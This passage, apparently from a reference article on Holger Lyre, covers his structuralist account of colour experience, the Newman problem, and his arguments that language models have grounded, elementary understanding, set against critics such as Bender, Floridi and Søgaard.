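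That argument is part of his case for reducing experience to brain activity, and it is why he denies that the theory is a structural realism about experience like the one he defends in physics. The reduction also depends on the assumption that experience cannot vary independently of the brain. Lyre admits that he has no argument for this assumption except that it suits the scientific spirit of the project. A dualist could therefore accept the entire mapping and treat it as a law connecting two different things.

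### What would count as evidence

Researchers can test the match with representational similarity analysis, which compares a table of how different each pair of colours looks with a table of how different the brain's responses to each pair are. In 2009 Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger found the similarity structure of colour space in V4, an area of the visual cortex. Lyre treats V4 as a candidate for the neural side of the mapping.

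The thesis would gain support if differences between people's similarity judgements correlated with differences in their neural maps. A change in judgements without any change in neural structure would be strong evidence against it. A mismatch in V4 alone would be weaker evidence, since the relevant map might be elsewhere, and this makes the general thesis hard to refute. A match would not be decisive either, because any area that sorts colours well enough to guide behaviour might reproduce their similarities, whether or not it contributes to experience.

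There is also a dispute about whether anyone has observed the right kind of neural structure. *Neural Representations Unobserved* argues that nobody has, at any scale of space or time. Lyre concedes that brain imaging gives only indirect access to the relevant groups of neurons. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* argues that researchers also need some form of first-person access to experience, "however indirect or messy", because otherwise they would have nothing to compare the neural structure with.

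Lyre predicts that, if the theory is right and each experience depends on its place in the whole, people with red–green colour blindness experience all colours differently from other people, even the blues and yellows they can tell apart. This prediction does not give the theory an independent test. Similarity judgements can show that their colour space has a different shape, but it follows that blue itself looks different to them only if we already accept that its look consists in its place in that space.

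Researchers can use structuralist methods without accepting structuralist metaphysics. Someone who believes in intrinsic qualities, for example, can still compare tables of similarities to find out where the brain encodes colour. Kob (2023), in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, worries that the two have become so entangled that people who doubt the philosophical thesis may also reject the methods, and defends the methods separately. Kob thinks the older approach, which compares conditions in which people do and do not consciously perceive something, lacks a reliable way to measure states of consciousness. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* (2026) adds that such experiments mostly look for what makes a stimulus conscious and leave out what the experience is like. Separating the methods from the metaphysics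 seems right, and most of the evidence so far supports the methods more than it supports Lyre's stronger claim.

### Could your red be my green?

The stronger claim matters most for a thought experiment in which two people behave alike and have the same functional organization, but one sees as green what the other sees as red. If the colour circle were symmetrical, such a swap would leave every similarity between colours intact. Lyre replies first that the real colour space is asymmetrical. People can distinguish more shades of red and green than of yellow and blue, and red can be more saturated than yellow, so a swap would change what people say about which colours are similar.

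This leaves open the possibility of inverted experience in a creature whose colour space is symmetrical. Lyre answers that an inversion would clash with connections between the senses, such as the fact that dark objects get hotter in the sun than light ones. The answer works best against an inversion that happens suddenly to an adult. Someone with inverted experience from birth would have learned that the surfaces that look light to her get hotter. A structuralist will reply that those surfaces then look dark to her, since her experience of them has the same connections as our experience of dark things, but this assumes the point in dispute. Lyre grants that he cannot rule out inversion as a bare metaphysical possibility, but thinks that appealing to intrinsic qualities of this sort only restates the mystery.

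### The Newman problem

The theory so far relates experience to the brain, which leaves open how a pattern of relations in the brain can be about anything in the world. The mathematician Max Newman raised the general difficulty in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's claim that we can know only the structure of the physical world.

If someone claims that some relation puts a coin, a key and a spoon in order, the claim is bound to be true. We can let the relation consist of the pairs (coin, key), (key, spoon) and (coin, spoon), whether or not these pairs correspond to weight, age or anything else. We therefore learn from the claim only that there are three things. Russell accepted this point and wrote to Newman that he "had not really intended to say what in fact I did say".

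The problem arises for the brain at the senses. Light, pressure and chemicals all become electrical activity in nerve cells, so on Lyre's account the brain receives only differences, not the nature of what caused them. A pattern of differences would then fit any collection in the world with enough members.

Lyre's solution follows Russell's own, which was that we are directly acquainted with some relations in space and time. Suppose something touches your arm in one place and then in another. The two touches activate different nerve fibres, one after the other, so a separation in space and an order in time outside the nervous system produce a separation and an order inside it, even though the nerves do not transmit the mechanical force. Lyre holds that spatiotemporal relations, unlike any others, can be carried into the nervous system because neurons are themselves in space and time.

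Colours and tastes are not spatiotemporal, so he needs a second step. We see a black surface and feel that it is hot, and we feel a sugar cube on the tongue while we taste it. He argues that such overlaps extend the connection that space and time provide to the rest of the system.

The weak point is the move from having a relation to representing it. A row of falling dominoes also preserves the order of events, but it does not represent that order. Artiga (2024), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, traces much of the appeal of structural representation to maps. A traveller finds the way by exploiting a match between the map and the land, so a brain that exploits a similar match seems to represent in the same way. Lyre requires that the match be exploited and that it have a causal basis in the world. If part of your brain happened to resemble the layout of a lunar crater, it would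 not represent the crater unless you had been there or had used the resemblance. These two conditions arguably do as much to meet Newman's objection as the special status of space and time does, because they exclude most accidental matches by themselves.

Kleiner observes in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* that Lyre's answer concerns what an individual subject can represent. It does not help a scientist who claims that conscious experience has a certain mathematical structure, since that claim may also convey only how many elements there are. We can use ordinary words to indicate which feature we mean when we study human subjects, but we cannot rely on words in this way with animals or language models, so the problem applies to them in full.

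Kleiner's remedy is to change what such a claim means. Besides a definable relation with the right structure, there must be a feature of experience that persists through exactly those changes that preserve the relation. For example, if three patches look yellow, orange and red, in that order, the middle patch looks intermediate in colour between the other two. This feature persists if yellow and red change places, but not if orange and red do. An arbitrary list of pairs or triples need not correspond to any experienced feature that behaves like this.

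Kleiner concedes that the method is uninformative when a structure has no symmetries, because then only the change that leaves everything in place preserves it, and adding further relations doesn't affect the test. The less symmetry a structure has, the less the test can show about its relations. This is awkward for Lyre, because his best reply to the inverted spectrum is that the real colour space is so asymmetrical.

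### Artificial networks

Lyre extended the problem from the brain to AI in *Structural representation and the Newman problem of the brain and AI*, published in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in 2025. Artificial networks were already closely related to his theory, because self-organizing maps are artificial networks and researchers use representational similarity analysis to compare deep networks with brains. If a network's table of colour differences matches a person's, the two share a structure. This does not show that the network experiences colour, because the theory does not address what makes a system conscious.

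Lyre's 2022 answer is hard to apply to a network trained only on text. It has no skin or retina on which two stimuli could be side by side. Its input is a sequence of numbers that stand for pieces of words. These numbers follow the order of the text, which can differ from the order of events because a sentence can mention the later of two events first. If the network has an internal model of space, it must have acquired it from descriptions, without the kind of contact that Lyre describes for touch.

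A robot with cameras and pressure sensors looks like a better candidate, but it exposes an ambiguity in the argument. Neighbouring points in a camera image may be stored far apart in a computer's memory, and the program keeps track of which points are neighbours by numbering them. The robot may fail the test if spatial relations have to reappear as physical spatial relations inside the system. It can pass if the system only has to track and use those relations, but then it no longer matters that neurons are located in space.

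## Whether AI systems understand

Lyre began asking whether artificial networks can mean anything several years before he raised the Newman problem about them. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (Lyre 2019) starts from AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. By 2024 Lyre had moved on to large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. He argued that they already understand language in an elementary sense.

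### Does AlphaGo play Go?

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on built-in expert knowledge and examined more than 100 million positions a second. AlphaGo instead learned from millions of human moves and then from games against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone and beat AlphaGo 100 games to nil.

Lyre mapped possible AI systems along three main dimensions. Generalization is the range of tasks a system can handle, self-learning is its ability to improve without programmed rules, and semantic grounding is what gives its words or internal states their meaning. The published version, *The State Space of Artificial Intelligence* (Lyre 2020), expands these to ten dimensions. It makes self-learning one of six "self-x" capacities, along with self-repair, self-replication, self-exploration, self-explanation and self-consciousness,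 and divides grounding into functional, causal and social kinds.

Lyre does not count speed or accuracy among the dimensions of AI, because a pocket calculator is faster than a person at arithmetic without being intelligent. He also left out embodiment, expecting self-repair and self-replication to cover it. That seems doubtful, since a robot that cannot repair itself still has a body, and in his later work he treats bodies as important for meaning.

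His answer to the title question depends on the kind of grounding. Go stones do not refer to anything outside the game, so a system that has learned their roles has everything essential to their meaning in the game. But Ludwig Wittgenstein held that following rules requires a public practice. He imagined a god who creates a two-minute copy of part of England, in which someone does exactly what an English mathematician does when calculating. On Lyre's reading, this person does not calculate, because the copy has no practice of mathematics. By the same standard, AlphaGo does not play Go. Lyre found Wittgenstein's position radical, but he kept social practice as one of the three kinds of grounding, and AlphaGo lacks it.

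Translation programs such as DeepL were a harder case. They learn from texts by people who are in contact with the world, so the patterns they extract include patterns in the world. Lyre called this indirect grounding, but wrote that one would hardly want to assume that the programs truly understand the texts. Four years later he said LLMs had the same indirect grounding and concluded that they do understand, if only a little. The main addition to his argument was evidence about what happens inside the models.

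### Five ways to test for understanding

Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, distinguishes five ways to find out whether a system understands what it writes:

- observe how it behaves, as in the Turing test
- apply philosophical theories of meaning to it
- examine its internal mechanisms
- ask it whether it understands
- ask it to explain or justify its answers

Behaviour alone cannot settle whether an AI system understands, however impressive it is. In 2023 GPT-4 wrote a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, with every line rhyming. Its training data almost certainly did not contain this task. But the philosopher Ned Block had imagined a program that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. Lyre accepts that no such table could exist in practice and that LLMs do not work like this, but the example shows that a system could behave like someone who understands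 while understanding nothing.

Asking a system whether it understands is no better a test, because a model can learn to answer yes or no from its training. When Lyre asked ChatGPT in November 2023, it answered that it lacked "true comprehension or awareness". He suspected that OpenAI had tuned it to avoid any suggestion of consciousness.

Lyre prefers to start from theories of meaning because large networks are opaque and he thinks critics have assumed too much about how LLMs work. But a theory only specifies what to look for, so researchers still have to examine the mechanisms. His main evidence comes from researchers who did look inside the models, so either opacity is less of an obstacle than he suggests or his evidence is weaker than he needs.

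The theories also conflict. Someone who thinks that causal contact with things gives words their meaning will not accept functional role as another part of meaning. Lyre takes one criterion from each family of theories and treats the three as dimensions along which a system can be more or less grounded. In 2020 he called the three-way division a working hypothesis and conceded that functional and social grounding might merge.

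### Three kinds of grounding

Functional grounding comes from the role something plays within a system. A bishop in chess is the piece that moves and captures along diagonals, and it stands for nothing else in the world. DeepMind's MuZero learns chess by playing against itself, and Lyre holds that the model it builds of the game is enough to give the pieces meaning.

Lyre denies that winning is what matters and contrasts MuZero with Deep Blue, which relied on knowledge its programmers had built in. But if a bishop's meaning is just its role, Deep Blue's program contained that role too, as he had granted in 2020. Learning may make a system more flexible or more independent of its programmers, but a theory of functional roles gives no obvious reason why a role's origin should affect meaning.

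In language, functional roles include inferences. For example, someone who says that ants are insects is committed to saying that ants are animals. LLMs pick up networks of such connections, and Lyre judges their functional grounding to be decent.

Social grounding extends these roles to how a speaker interacts with others. Lyre thinks that LLMs acquire it as people include them in conversation and begin to treat them as partners, much as children learn a language. Part of it comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people prefer. He calls the models' social grounding weak and compares the strongest models with young children.

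The comparison leaves out that adults gradually hold children responsible for what they say, as well as correcting them. A dictionary is useful in our linguistic practices too, but nobody counts it as a member of the language community. A model that replies and that its users can correct is closer to being a participant than a dictionary is, but its usefulness cannot be the reason.

Causal grounding requires a connection with the things that words are about. Models that learn only from text have no perception of their own. Lyre argues that they have an indirect connection because the people who wrote the texts perceived and acted in the world, and their writing reflects much of its structure.

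A thought experiment shows how the connection could become more direct. The first Papageno has grown up in a bare room with unlimited books, newspapers, radio and telephone calls, but no pictures. Lyre considers his situation essentially the same as that of a text-only LLM. A second Papageno also has images or video, although everything he sees could be fake. A third perceives the world directly but cannot move, like a patient with complete locked-in syndrome. A fourth has a body and can act.

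Lyre concludes that there is no sharp line between indirect and direct grounding. The sequence supports this, but the first Papageno, unlike an LLM, feels the floor, gets hungry and hears voices coming from somewhere, so he already has some experience to connect with words such as "hard", "food" and "near". That may be why it can seem obvious that he understands what he reads. The worry about fakes also concerns knowledge more than meaning. A false newspaper report can deceive the first Papageno just as a false video can deceive the second, but each has to understand what he reads or sees to be deceived by it.

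### World models

Lyre's main argument for indirect causal grounding is that LLMs develop world models, internal representations whose structure resembles that of part of the world. He cites a 2021 study in which Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the structure of colour space can be reconstructed from language models that have never perceived a colour. Lyre's theory of experience also relies on this space.

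In *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) compared 14 language models with brain scans of people taking in stories. Each word had a position in a model's internal space and a pattern of brain activity. The researchers used some of the words to fit a mapping from brain activity to the model's space, then tested it on others. With a vocabulary of 1,291 words from a Harry Potter text, the right word was among the ten nearest candidates up to about 25 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for guessing and about 6 per cent for an older technique for representing words. Larger models tended to match better. Because the scans recorded responses to language, the match shows that models organize words somewhat as people do, but it does not show that the words are about anything outside language.

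A structure also has to influence what the model does. *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence* (Defays, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small language model on move sequences from the board game Othello. They gave it only coordinates, with no information about the board or the rules. They found that its internal activity encoded the state of the board and that this encoding helped to cause its predictions. This is good evidence that the network has an internal model of the board and uses it. However, Othello is an easy case because the moves determine the board completely, whereas texts about the world are incomplete and often contradict each other.

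More recent work tests the connection between words and surroundings. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe an experiment from the same year by Wu and colleagues, who separated the parts of a model's input that represented a scene from the parts that represented language. Given a matching scene or caption, the model predicted the corresponding word more strongly than would be explained by how often the two occurred together. Wu and colleagues traced the effect to components in the middle layers that carry information from the scene to the point of prediction. Disabling some of these components made the predictions worse.

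Other findings count against a close match with human understanding. Floridi and his co-authors cite a 2024 study by Jones, Bergen and Trott as showing that models trained on both images and text respond to some features of pictures as people do, but differ from people over what can be done with an object. They also cite work from 2025 by Zur and colleagues, in which models moved among alternative continuations at each word, and infer that LLMs have no stable beliefs. That inference is only a weak objection to grounding, because someone who keeps changing her mind about when a train leaves is still thinking about the train.

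### From structure to understanding

Even if LLMs have world models, it does not follow that these models are about the world, because matching structures are easy to find, as the Newman problem shows. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, replies that the match is not arbitrary, because the measure of distance between words in an LLM is fixed in advance and the LLM uses these distances to draw inferences.

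Søgaard also points out that models of different languages arrange words so similarly that researchers can align the models and extract a bilingual dictionary without any examples of translations. He thinks this would be impossible if the models had learned only syntax and inferences. The similarity shows that the models share a structure, but that structure might belong to human ways of describing the world. Søgaard allows for this by claiming only "weak" reference, which is reference to some representation of the world and not to the world in itself.

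Søgaard classifies Lyre with those who base reference on structural similarity alone. That is slightly unfair, because Lyre also appeals to a causal chain through human authors, and the argument needs both parts. Søgaard's example shows why a causal chain is not enough. Two models learn from the sentence "Benny slams the door". One learns to predict "door" after "slams", and the other learns to predict it after "Benny". Both have the same causal connection with the text, but only the first has learned something sensible about doors. Structural similarity is not enough either, because a structure with no causal connection to doors could match them by accident.

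In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière add a condition about how a model acquires its internal states. On their account, a state refers to something if it carries information about it and if training preserved the state because that information was useful. Developers often tune chatbots to give accurate answers, and accuracy depends on the world, so this stage of training can meet the second condition. They are less sure that learning to predict text can meet it alone. Lyre, by contrast, thinks that world models arise mainly while a network learns to predict text and that human feedback chiefly adds social grounding. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, Lyre may be relying most on the stage of training that is least certain to give a model's states reference.

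They also deny that having internal states with content is enough for understanding language. Lyre infers understanding from grounding with hardly any argument. The inference is plausible if "elementary understanding" just means having grounded representations and using them to produce sensible text, but then a critic can accept everything he says about grounding and dispute only whether to call this "understanding".

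### Octopuses, parrots and borrowed meaning

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment in which two people stranded on separate islands talk through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict what each will say. Bender and Koller hold that it will never grasp what the words mean, because it has never encountered the things they refer to. In 2021 Bender and other colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", arguing that they combine words according to statistics without any reference to meaning.

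Lyre thinks that both comparisons make direct contact with the world a condition of all meaning. He replies that meaning includes more than reference and that contact can be indirect. He also tries to shift the burden of proof to the sceptic with the idea of a "semantic zombie", which would behave as if its words had meaning although they had none. Philosophers who believe in zombies without consciousness can say that consciousness has no effect on behaviour, but he argues that they cannot say the same of meaning, because we attribute meaningful mental states in order to explain behaviour. The sceptic therefore has to explain how an LLM can behave as it does without such states.

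In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) defend a similar view with an argument about knowledge. What people already know can serve as evidence for further knowledge, so a learner need not go back to the original observations each time. Most of us know about ancient cities this way. But we learned to read about cities after years of seeing and touching things. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who also defend indirect connections, admit that LLMs' complete dependence on human intermediaries is a substantial difference.

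Sceptics need to explain why LLMs appear competent, and Floridi and colleagues attribute this to the structure that human authors have put into texts. They write that "inheritance is not possession", meaning that a model benefits from the work humans have done to connect words with things but cannot do this work itself.

They set out the difference formally. For a person in a situation h, let P_human(h) be the set of propositions that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable sources, and let P_AI(h) be the set that a user reads into the model's output. The model is sound in that situation if

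P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

and it hallucinates if its output goes beyond what those sources support. People also have a further relation, experience, which connects them directly with possible states of the world. The diagram for LLMs has no such relation, and it assigns the interpretation of the output to the user.

This clearly explains when an answer is reliable. It does not prove that LLMs lack meaning, because the authors chose which relations to put in the diagram, and Lyre and his critics disagree about whether a model's internal states have content of their own.

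Floridi and his co-authors are less convincing on models that process images. They argue that pixels are only representations, so a model that connects the word "Paris" with pixels is still not connected to the city itself. But human nerves also turn light into electrical signals, and the brain receives only these signals. Floridi and his co-authors answer that people have experience. This answer makes consciousness a condition of grounding. Lyre rejects this condition and cites evidence that people process the meaning of words unconsciously. *Understanding without Consciousness*, by Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, also separates the structure of meaning from the experience of it, although part of its case depends on a contested use of quantum mathematics to model concepts.

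The sceptics have a stronger case about social practice. They distinguish taking part in a practice from being used by people who take part in it. They draw on a theory of meaning that requires a speaker to give reasons, make commitments and answer for them. LLMs can produce reasons, but it is much less clear that they can be held to a commitment, and this counts directly against the comparison with young children.

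### Robots, power and risk

In 2024 Lyre expected AI to move "very soon" from indirect to direct causal grounding, and wrote that fully grounded systems were "only a matter of time". He mentioned PaLM-E, a Google system that combined language and vision to control a robot, and models that accept images.

The first part of the forecast has held up well. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series learn from images, language, the robot's sense of its own position, and records of movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider such systems more interesting than a language model attached to a robot, since the model gains no new power to refer just because another component moves. In the newer systems, training preserves some internal states because they help the robot change its surroundings in the intended way. These systems resemble the fourth Papageno, who can both perceive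 and act.

It is harder to say whether the second part is coming true, because Lyre sets no threshold for full grounding. He holds that grounding comes in degrees and has no upper limit. A robot that handles objects well may also have very little social grounding. Floridi and his co-authors would not accept even a skilful robot as grounded, since they think current robots process sensor data without experiencing anything.

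Lyre thinks the dispute matters in practice. In 2024 he wrote that machines that act in a genuinely meaningful way "must be assumed incomparably more powerful" than parrots. In 2020 he had said that future systems might surpass human semantic abilities, with largely unknown consequences, and that this was presumably one of the big worries about superintelligence. The claim about power is reasonable, because a system that models the world can probably cope with more unfamiliar situations than one that repeats patterns. But a system without understanding can still be dangerous, since a program that controls a machine or gives medical advice can do harm whether or not its words mean anything to it. Lyre has also discussed the dangers of deep learning and language models in an interview announced by ITM in *Holger Lyre about AI*.
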